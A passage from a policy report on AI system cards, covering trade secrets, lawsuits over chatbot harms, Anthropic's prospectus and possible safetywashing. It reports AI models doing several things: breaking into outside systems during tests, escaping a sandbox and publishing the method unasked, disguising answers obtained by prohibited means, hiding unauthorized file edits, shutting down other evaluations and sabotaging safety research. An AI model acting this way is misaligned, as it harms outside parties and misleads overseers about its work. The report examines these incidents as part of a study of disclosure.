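where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and D is the number of tokens it learned from. (For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N counts those in use.) If a developer disclosed 10²⁶ operations and 20 trillion tokens, a rival could calculate that the model had about 830 billion parameters. This supports the claim that individually harmless facts can add up to a secret. But the calculation is only as good as the figures. "Trillions of tokens" could mean 2 trillion, which would imply 8.3 trillion parameters, or 50 trillion, which would imply 330 billion. A range that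 wide is of almost no use to a competitor.

**Test scores.** Developers advertise their best capability scores, so they can't plausibly claim that scores in general are secret. Rivals can also run many of the same tests on the released model. They can't easily repeat dangerous-capability tests, which often need a version without safeguards, but they won't learn how to train a better model from a score on a virology test. A bad safety score may well reduce the developer's sales, especially if a rival's salespeople quote it, but those sales would be lost because customers learned about the score.

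A well-designed test of a model can take months to build, and publishing it saves competitors the work. Elicitation techniques are more sensitive, because one that makes a model better at a hacking test may also make it better at ordinary programming. Developers have a reasonable case for withholding such techniques, but a much weaker one for leaving out how many attempts the model had, whether it could use tools and which version they tested. Readers need these facts to interpret a score, and competitors gain little from them.

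**Safeguards.** Developers sometimes publish details of effective filters that rivals could copy. In early 2025, Anthropic published a paper on its "constitutional classifiers", filters trained to block dangerous requests and answers, including how it built them and how much computing power they use. A developer may benefit if competitors adopt its safeguards, because a disaster involving any company's model could bring stricter rules for them all. Precise filtering rules, however, would be more useful to attackers than to competitors.

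An account of how an AI agent escaped its restrictions helps other developers prevent the same failure. It can also hint at the company's next research project by revealing a problem the company hasn't solved. That hint has some value to rivals, but developers building similar agents have probably met similar problems. Fear of embarrassment or legal liability is a more likely reason for a company to stay silent about an incident.

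The argument that rivals already know what a developer would disclose also has limits. Four leading developers may all know a technique that a newcomer doesn't, and publishing it would help the newcomer catch up. Outsiders also have no reliable way to find out what rivals know. But summarizing most of what a reader needs to judge a model's safety appears to give rivals little help.

### Separating rivals from attackers

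OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited competition and safety together as reasons for withholding details, but they justify withholding information for different lengths of time. A company can publish commercially sensitive details later because they usually become less useful to rivals as the field advances. Information that would help an attacker stays dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and some of it, such as instructions for making a pathogen, may always be dangerous.

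Commercial concerns and concerns about misuse also differ in who can safely see the information. A developer that has found a way around its own safeguards should want to tell competitors in confidence, since attackers may try the same method on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Sharing a method with competitors but not publishing it would suggest a real concern about misuse, while refusing to share it even in confidence would suggest that the company is protecting a commercial advantage.

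### Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word

A company that says disclosure would harm it has an interest in being believed, because it would be spared work and scrutiny. It may also have reasons for opposing disclosure that sound worse than the ones it gives. Jones Walker points out that summaries of training data could help plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits, who have been fighting in court to get this information. A company that feared those plaintiffs could make the same arguments about rivals that xAI makes. xAI's lawyers filed statements from two witnesses, Stanley and Barrett, to support its account, but these also came from the company's side.

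Those who dispute the claim that disclosure helps rivals are interested parties too. Rashkovich, who was counsel on LASST's brief, co-wrote *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), which notes that food, drug and car companies also resisted disclosure laws and that industries have regularly called such laws an attack on trade secrets. Companies make this complaint readily, which is a reason to ask for proof, but some of those earlier companies may have had real secrets to lose.

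Studying what rivals do with published information would give better evidence. Researchers could check whether competitors adopted a specific method, such as a way of filtering data, soon after one developer published it, and whether their models improved. They would need to compare it with similar methods that stayed secret, because companies often arrive at the same idea independently. Engineers who have moved between developers could estimate how much of a system card their new employer didn't already know, though confidentiality agreements would stop many from answering.

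Internal records from before a dispute would also be more convincing than arguments prepared for a judge. If a company had classified a test result as commercially sensitive months before any law required it to publish, its later claim would be easier to believe. Lawsuits over stolen secrets could also provide evidence, because a company must identify what was taken to win. xAI filed one against a former engineer in August 2025, according to PPC Land. If its list of stolen secrets included the sources and sizes of its datasets, that would support its case against AB 2013 better than the hypothetical example about Justia.

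## Legal records on disclosing and staying silent

If injured users sue an AI company, their lawyers can use what it wrote in its safety documentation as evidence against it. Fear of this could explain thin or missing documentation. But a company can also face penalties under American law for misleading documentation or for failing to tell users about a danger, so staying silent isn't always the legally safer choice.

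### Three kinds of liability

The most obvious danger for a company is a document that proves it knew about a risk. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm. A test result or an internal warning helps prove this, and courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. Proof of knowledge can also increase the damages. California allows punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety.

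Leaving a bad test result out of the system card gives a company limited protection, because plaintiffs whose case gets past its early stages can demand relevant internal records through discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad result raises a plaintiff's chance of winning $50 million from 20% to 40%, and that four plaintiffs in five would find an unpublished result through discovery. The average chance of losing the case is then 36% if the company stays silent and 40% if it publishes, so publishing adds $2 million in expected damages. Never running the test would have saved $8 million compared with running it and staying silent. On these figures, fear of damaging evidence is a much stronger reason to avoid a test than to hide its result. The calculation leaves out people who would sue only because they had read the card, and the chance that a court would consider it negligent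 not to test.

A company can also be liable because its document is false or misleading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the company intended to deceive. Investors can sue as well, but in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a central federal rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure silence. A company risks liability under that rule if it tells investors its model passed its biological tests and knowingly leaves out a worrying result, but not if it never mentions the tests. The risk of liability for misleading statements gives lawyers a reason to prefer short documents with few firm claims.

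Staying silent also creates liability where a company has a duty to warn. California requires manufacturers to warn of dangers that they knew about or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, so refusing to look for dangers isn't a safe defense. It is uncertain how far such rules apply to AI. Anthropic has told investors that the law has not settled whether AI systems are products or services, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). A system card may also be a poor warning, because few people who talk to a chatbot about their health will find a 120-page PDF. A court would probably care more about what appeared on their screens.

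### What plaintiffs have used against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Fortune (2025) quotes their claim that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". To support that claim, they must show what OpenAI knew.

Some of the Raines' evidence came from system cards. Their complaint cited GPT-4o's score of 100% in a self-harm category, which OpenAI had measured with single questions. For GPT-5's card, OpenAI used conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, and GPT-4o's score fell to 73.5%. Within three weeks of GPT-5's launch, this unflattering result from OpenAI's better test was in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the next card should leave older models out. That would deprive readers of comparisons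 like this one, which showed how much GPT-4o's perfect score had depended on an easy test.

The family amended their complaint in October 2025 to rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. According to TIME, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm, while the May 2024 version required it to stay in the conversation without encouraging or enabling self-harm. The amended complaint also cites a revision that removed suicide and self-harm from a list of disallowed content two months before Adam died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

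The family's side expects to prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards with "full knowledge" of the consequences (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*). That proof would support punitive damages. However, the published text records what OpenAI changed but not why. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

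Other evidence did not depend on publication. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the original complaint alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. The family's *First Amended Complaint* describes his decline as something those systems "tracked but never stopped". This evidence wouldn't exist if OpenAI had not monitored conversations, so developers have a perverse incentive not to monitor, as they do with testing.

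Plaintiffs have also used developers' public admissions as evidence. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of April 2025, it wrote that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the remark. The same complaint includes Jan Leike's statement on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sam Altman's reply that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it. The complaint calls this reply "hollow assurances". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says that Altman "agreed" with the criticism. An executive who publicly concedes a problem thus gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it, and possibly evidence of a broken promise.

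Both complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week, which matches press accounts of GPT-4o's launch. That week was for tests of catastrophic risks, so the allegation is weak evidence of how OpenAI tested conversations with people in distress, though it may still persuade a jury. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for a user named Allan Brooks, alleges both that OpenAI cut testing short and that it sold ChatGPT "without a single warning to consumers". If OpenAI had published less, his lawyers would have had less to quote but a stronger argument that it failed to warn users.

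OpenAI's defense in the Raine case is mostly about matters other than disclosure. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI argues that he broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and that he had begun having suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used the chatbot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If causation decides the case, OpenAI's documents will matter less than the complaints suggest.

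The early rulings don't show how much weight courts will give such documents. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but he ruled only that it could run alongside a related case in state court (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The number of suits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

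Complaints show that plaintiffs use what a company publishes, but they don't show that the company has withheld anything for fear of being sued. OpenAI already faced many of these suits when it published the GPT-6 Astra card, including the bad news, on launch day. SB 53 required a report by then, so the card doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without that requirement.

### Inquiries after the 2026 break-ins

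In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe. Anthropic received a civil investigative demand from the FTC in October, Almazora reports. The demand is a compulsory request for information covering consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

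This sequence is weak evidence that disclosure invites investigation, though a company's lawyers could read it as a warning against candor. Axios reported that the FTC's probe was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have started the probe, but it may have influenced what the FTC asked for later. Hawley's investigation did follow the disclosure, but it concerned the attack itself, which Hugging Face had made public before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. By staying silent, OpenAI could at most have concealed its role, and only if Hugging Face's investigators never traced the intruders.

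Incidents with outside victims are a poor guide to what happens when a company discloses an internal test result, because outsiders may never learn about a worrying score in a virology test, for example. Comparing companies that disclosed incidents with those that stayed silent would help, but researchers can't identify a silent company until its secret comes out, and the secrets that come out are probably the ones that attract the harshest response.

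### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A prospectus carries much more legal risk than a system card, because a company is liable to investors if its prospectus contains a material false statement or omits a material fact the law requires, even if the mistake was innocent. The company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to disclose every serious danger in it.

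Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several of them qualify the kind of reassurance found in system cards:

- Anthropic's safeguards are "incomplete" and people have circumvented them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes.
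- Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
- Deciding whether a model is safe to release takes judgment, and Anthropic can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict, in the summary given by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
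- Some capabilities may come to light only after release, a passage that The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes.

Anthropic wrote that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", wording that shows the influence of securities law. Federal appeals judges in California have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, so it is more careful to acknowledge that safeguards have already been circumvented.

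The filing also described four models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced similar break-ins over the summer, so investors may mainly have learned more about known incidents.

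Fear of omitting something made Anthropic's S-1 long, but not necessarily informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought that the company was playing down the danger, and complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. A warning that evaluations may miss something protects the company against claims by investors, but it applies to every model Anthropic will ever release, so it doesn't help a customer judge a particular one, as a test score would. If developers faced the same liability for omissions in system cards, they might well publish longer cards with more warnings and fewer firm conclusions.

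Anthropic also separates its legally required commitments from its voluntary ones. On its voluntary commitments page, it describes one framework for complying with SB 53 and other rules, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary safety policy". SB 53 forbids false statements about whether a developer follows its legally required framework. Separating the two lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary policy without extending that legal duty to the extra promises, although the FTC could still treat a false claim about either as deceptive.

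### Company forecasts and the 1995 safe harbor

Company forecasts provide stronger evidence on whether fear of lawsuits suppresses disclosure. In December 1995, Congress created a safe harbor that protects a company from liability for a forecast that proves wrong, provided the company labeled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

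In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared the earnings and sales forecasts of 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the law. More companies issued forecasts afterwards, and they issued more of them. The increase was larger for companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits had held them back. The law applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare. A booming technology market could explain part of the rise, though it less easily explains why the rise was larger for companies at higher risk of being sued.

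Later studies disagree about how lawsuits generally affect disclosure. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions and found that companies gave investors less information after being sued. Consistent with this, *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies issued more forecasts after state laws, adopted at different times, made one kind of shareholder suit harder to bring. But *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied three other legal changes and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when they expected less litigation, mainly by cutting forecasts of bad news.

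The findings may differ because the legal changes affected different liabilities. The 1995 safe harbor made it less risky to publish a forecast that turned out wrong, but did nothing to protect companies that hid bad news. A change that makes lawsuits harder in general also protects companies that stay silent. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner found that companies gave advance notice of about 25% of very bad quarterly results, compared with less than 10% of other results. He attributed this partly to fear of being sued for waiting to disclose bad news.

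For AI, the safest inference is that lawyers' fears can change what a company volunteers, and that whether it discloses more or less depends on which liability a law reduces. The size of the effect carries over less well, because a forecast concerns the future and anyone can check it within months, whereas most of a system card reports past tests. A safe harbor copied from the 1995 law would protect a developer's prediction that its model will remain safe, but not a false account of a test result. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is closer to what a developer worried about liability would need, at least for claims about catastrophic risk.

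### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Hospitals long advised doctors to say little after an error, for fear of malpractice claims. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan Health System instead began telling patients about errors, apologizing, and offering compensation when it judged the care inadequate. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) examined the health system's records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75, and the health system resolved claims faster and spent less on them.

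The study covered one health system and had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. A stronger test, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia et al., 2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with hospitals that did not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, and none had worse trends. This is good evidence that hospitals can be candid without ruinous costs, but it does little to show that other hospitals would match Michigan's savings.

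The result was not obvious in advance, because disclosure tells some patients about injuries they would never have noticed. Suppose 100 patients suffer an avoidable injury, 20 find out by themselves, and half of those make a claim, so the hospital faces ten claims. If it tells all 100, claims will rise if more than ten of them make one. An apology and a fair offer could keep the number from rising above ten, but an apology alone may not. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, studied state laws that stop plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology in court. The laws made little difference for surgeons, but other doctors faced more lawsuits.

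AI developers come closest to the Michigan program when they notify the victims of an incident, as Anthropic says it did after its models' break-ins. A developer that also explained the failure and paid for the damage might avoid some lawsuits. A system card, by contrast, is written for strangers, usually before anyone has been hurt, and comes with no apology or compensation. If people are harmed months later, their lawyers can still quote it.

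## What system cards contain besides safety evidence

Customers and journalists read a system card on launch day, when they are forming their opinions of the new model, so the card serves as promotion as well as evidence. Anthropic's June 2026 launch post for two models, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, refers readers to the system card for its safety tests just before presenting feedback from early customers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that a better reputation for safety will probably help companies attract customers and talented staff. A card can build that reputation by informing readers or simply by impressing them.

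A system card can bring its developer publicity without any sales language, as two articles about Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview show. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) used the card's results table to report that the model led 17 of 18 comparisons, and added that nobody had independently verified the figures. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) took its headline from the same card, which describes 20 hours of sessions between the model and a psychiatrist.

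### How researchers code the text

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a keyword search of the cards for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75% of the cards had fields specifically about safety. Words related to information security appeared for 288 models, and words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256. The number of downloads did not predict how much a card contained about safety, and who developed the model mattered more. However, a keyword search cannot distinguish a disclaimer from a test result, and the researchers complain that many safety sections consist of disclaimers.

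*AI Transparency Atlas* used a finer scale, coding each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The project also scored 50 models automatically, for less than $3 in total. Three language models coded documents found by web search, and the majority decided. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned about 80% of the available points. The scale rewards detail, so a full description of a weak test scores as well as a full description of a strong one. It does not penalize late publication.

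In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) closely read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow each step from a test result to the decision to release the model. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for example, separates the danger before safeguards from the danger that remains after them, so readers can see how much depends on the safeguards. One person's close reading is hard to replicate, but it can find a missing step in an argument, which a keyword count would not.

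The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, took a similar approach to the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, assessing the documents rather than the models. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. OpenAI and Google had similar weaknesses, and Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compared with competitors'.

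Testing the models independently was difficult too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, the programming tool Claude Code passed it to an older model, while the API returned a refusal. Evaluators had to decide whether to count these cases as failures. They could not test Mythos 5 because it was not publicly available.

### Where the pages go

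The corrected version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has 245 pages. The table divides them by subject, using the page numbers in the card's table of contents.

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 91 | 37% |
| Chemical, biological and autonomy risks | 31 | 13% |
| Cyber abilities | 7 | 3% |
| Harmful requests, bias and misuse | 17 | 7% |
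| The model's own possible welfare | 46 | 19% |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 | 8% |
| General capability results | 18 | 7% |
| Front matter and introduction | 15 | 6% |

About 60% of the card is therefore about safety. Subsections on outside testing or assessment take up about 11 pages, four of them about welfare. Anthropic mostly describes its methods and their limitations alongside the results, so a page count cannot separate the three. Only one subsection is headed "Limitations", and it concerns a single 24-hour check.

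The division by subject also understates how much of the card could help sell the model. The section on autonomy risks includes a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic needed that figure to discuss whether AI was speeding up its own research, but a customer might well take it as a recommendation. General capability results fill only 7% of the pages, yet R&D World based its entire article on them.

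OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, seems to devote an even larger share to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed it section by section in *GPT 5.5*. Sections 3 to 9 cover disallowed content, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, alignment, bias and dangerous capabilities, and none is a general benchmark section. Despite this focus on safety, he found the card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and doubted that its tests would detect a new alignment problem.

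Total length is no better as a measure. The reported page counts are 319 for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. But Google spreads its evidence over several documents, so its count depends on which ones are included. For Gemini 3 Pro, Samadi read a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods.

Long cards are also hard to use. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that the system cards in its collection averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written for the forum LessWrong, even a reviewer who regularly covers system cards admits to skipping parts of Anthropic's 319-page card. Two days after publishing that card, Anthropic corrected several figures that carried the wrong model's name.

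A long card also may not answer a specialist's question. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotions, and other patterns that it extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It suggested that negative emotions may drive some bad behavior. But *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that the card does not report both kinds of measurement for the episodes in which the model concealed something or failed at a task. Readers therefore cannot properly compare the emotional explanation with a simpler one, that the model was responding to its situation. The card did, however, contain enough detail for outsiders to identify this gap.

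### The Mythos Preview card

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on April 7, 2026, and said in the card that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to selected partners, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic limited access mainly because the model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and often write working attacks on them. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model.

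The card also describes alarming behavior by earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained broad internet access and emailed him. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case, the model obtained an answer by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. It also hid unauthorized file changes from the record of edits, and once shut down other researchers' evaluations after being warned to be careful.

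Critics suspected that such stories advertised the model's power. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credited Anthropic with restraint, but he quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Marcus was harsher in a later post, *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable* compared the launch to the showman P.T. Barnum drawing crowds to a hidden circus act. In a post quoted in NewsX's *Mythos drama*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun instead blamed "self-delusion", which would mean that Anthropic believed what it wrote.

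The timing is weak evidence for the accusation of marketing. A valuation can rise for many reasons, and Anthropic had written in April that it planned to block dangerous cyber requests in models for general release. Fable 5 was released in June with safeguards strict enough to frustrate its evaluators. One would expect this sequence if the company was sincere, though it doesn't show that the original danger justified withholding the model.

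A stronger objection is that the model was not such a leap. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport noted that it scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and called this solid incremental progress. The failure rate also roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%. However, the benchmark gives a model descriptions of known weaknesses to reproduce, so it reveals little about the model's ability to find new ones or turn them into attacks.

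Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser is more directly relevant to attacks. Opus 4.6 exploited a set of Firefox bugs only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Anthropic disclosed that the test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defenses, and that almost every success used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. It also repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

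Outside testers, whom the card's cyber section does not name, also found a large improvement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks had no active defenders. Because the developer relayed these findings, they are weaker evidence than a report from the testers, but they include failures that an advertisement would probably have left out. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that security experts agreed that the capabilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims.

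Some of the card's admissions make Anthropic look less competent without making its model look more powerful. The company had not understood the level of risk when it first let staff use early versions. The 24-hour safety check it had introduced before that internal use missed the most worrying behavior. Late in the process, the company also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Other passages make the model look less capable. Staff had claimed that Mythos Preview made major research contributions by itself, but when Anthropic followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller or of a different kind.

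These admissions fit better with a company that wants a reputation for honesty, which is also worth money, than with one that wrote the card only to advertise the model's power. They also carried relatively little commercial risk, because the most serious incidents involved earlier versions and Anthropic was not offering the final one for general sale. Admitting a fault in a model that customers are about to use is riskier, as Anthropic did in its September 2026 card when it wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

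Evidence from outside the company also indicates that the reported behavior is a real problem. After a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, its researchers studied how Mythos 5 had justified its actions. The model gave reasons for treating a software maintainer as an intended target, but those reasons were not evidence that the maintainer was one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) concludes that the model's reasoning seemed to favor whatever would let it complete its task acceptably. Anthropic similarly described the Mythos Preview incidents as attempts to finish a user's task by unacceptable means.

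### Hiding weaknesses and dramatizing danger

Marketing can lead a developer to hide weaknesses in a system card to make a model look safe, or to dramatize dangers to make it look powerful. Anthropic's summary of Mythos Preview could serve both purposes, since it describes the model as the best-aligned the company has released and also as probably its greatest alignment risk. Both claims can be true. If a new model misbehaves half as often as an older one but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm is five times as great. But both claims also suit the company, so readers should look for the evidence behind each.

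Weaknesses are easiest to hide in summaries and comparisons. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic said Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. But the system card reports AISI tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other text and its handling of self-harm also got worse. Simula considers this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows. The launch post could still be accurate, because the average can be low even if one kind of behavior becomes much more common. Readers also need the starting rate to judge the sevenfold increase, because a rise from 1 task in 1,000 would matter much less than a rise from 1 in 10.

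The choice of number can also make a decline look small. According to Zvi, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on OpenAI's test of hidden malicious instructions and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. That is a drop of only 3.5 percentage points, but if the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. He also complains that OpenAI often compared GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses much more computing power, with the ordinary GPT-5.4. Without a score for GPT-5.4 Pro, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the new model.

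A summary that mentions improvements on safety tests should also mention declines on tests of similar importance. Each result should appear beside the previous model's score on the same test with the same settings, and the number of attempts should be stated.

A dramatized account usually leaves out the conditions of the test. Anthropic's story about the sandbox is much less frightening with the card's explanation that the user had told the model to escape, and that the computer it escaped from did not hold the model itself. The card also reports attempts at concealment in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, which could still mean up to 100 cases over 10 million interactions. A plain account needs to include the test conditions, the rate, the scale of use and the tests that the model failed.

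By that standard, readers added some of the drama. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic had built an AI that could "break into almost any computer on Earth". The outside tests in the card do not support that. But Anthropic could easily have foreseen that people would repeat the anecdote about the researcher's sandwich more than the failed attack on an industrial system. Such an anecdote is harmless when the card also reports the failures prominently, as leaving them out would mislead readers.

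### Evidence of safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, so it may score higher on a test labeled "safety" even if its developer did no additional safety work.

To find out how easily this could happen, they collected benchmark scores for a group of chat models. They combined the capability benchmarks into one score per model, using a statistical method that finds the weighted mix on which the models differ most. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. With no ties, the measure is

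ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value near 1 means that the safety test mostly ranks models by ability.

MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to measure alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with a combined score for general ability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test and so correlates better with almost anything. But a developer could still have raised its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and called the result progress on alignment.

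The study shows that safetywashing was possible, but not that any company did it deliberately. A safety gain that comes from greater ability can still be real. For example, a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients. The study's data come from 2024 models, and recent system cards rely on different tests.

Repeating the calculation for those newer tests would be difficult because it requires many models' scores on the same test, and Campsie and colleagues found that developers often test different things or run the same benchmark under different conditions. A company that compares only its own successive models will usually see ability and safety scores rise together and cannot tell which caused the other. Some results are easier to interpret. Mythos Preview made fewer false statements than its predecessors, which greater ability might explain. It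 also cooperated with misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6. Greater ability explains that less well, since a more capable model could just as easily be more useful to an attacker. Anthropic also said that the model's abilities had made it riskier, which is the opposite of safetywashing.

People also use the word more loosely, for safety documents that earn a company a better reputation than its conduct deserves. Simula's review comes closest to evidence of this, because it found that the headline was reassuring despite declines in safety. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions in its training data, and had added a safeguard that weakened the model on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. But Simula learned of the declines from the card itself, so Anthropic had played them down without concealing them. The summary alone doesn't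 show whether its author was optimistic or cynical. Earlier drafts might, particularly if they showed that someone had moved a bad result out of the summary after the marketing staff read it.

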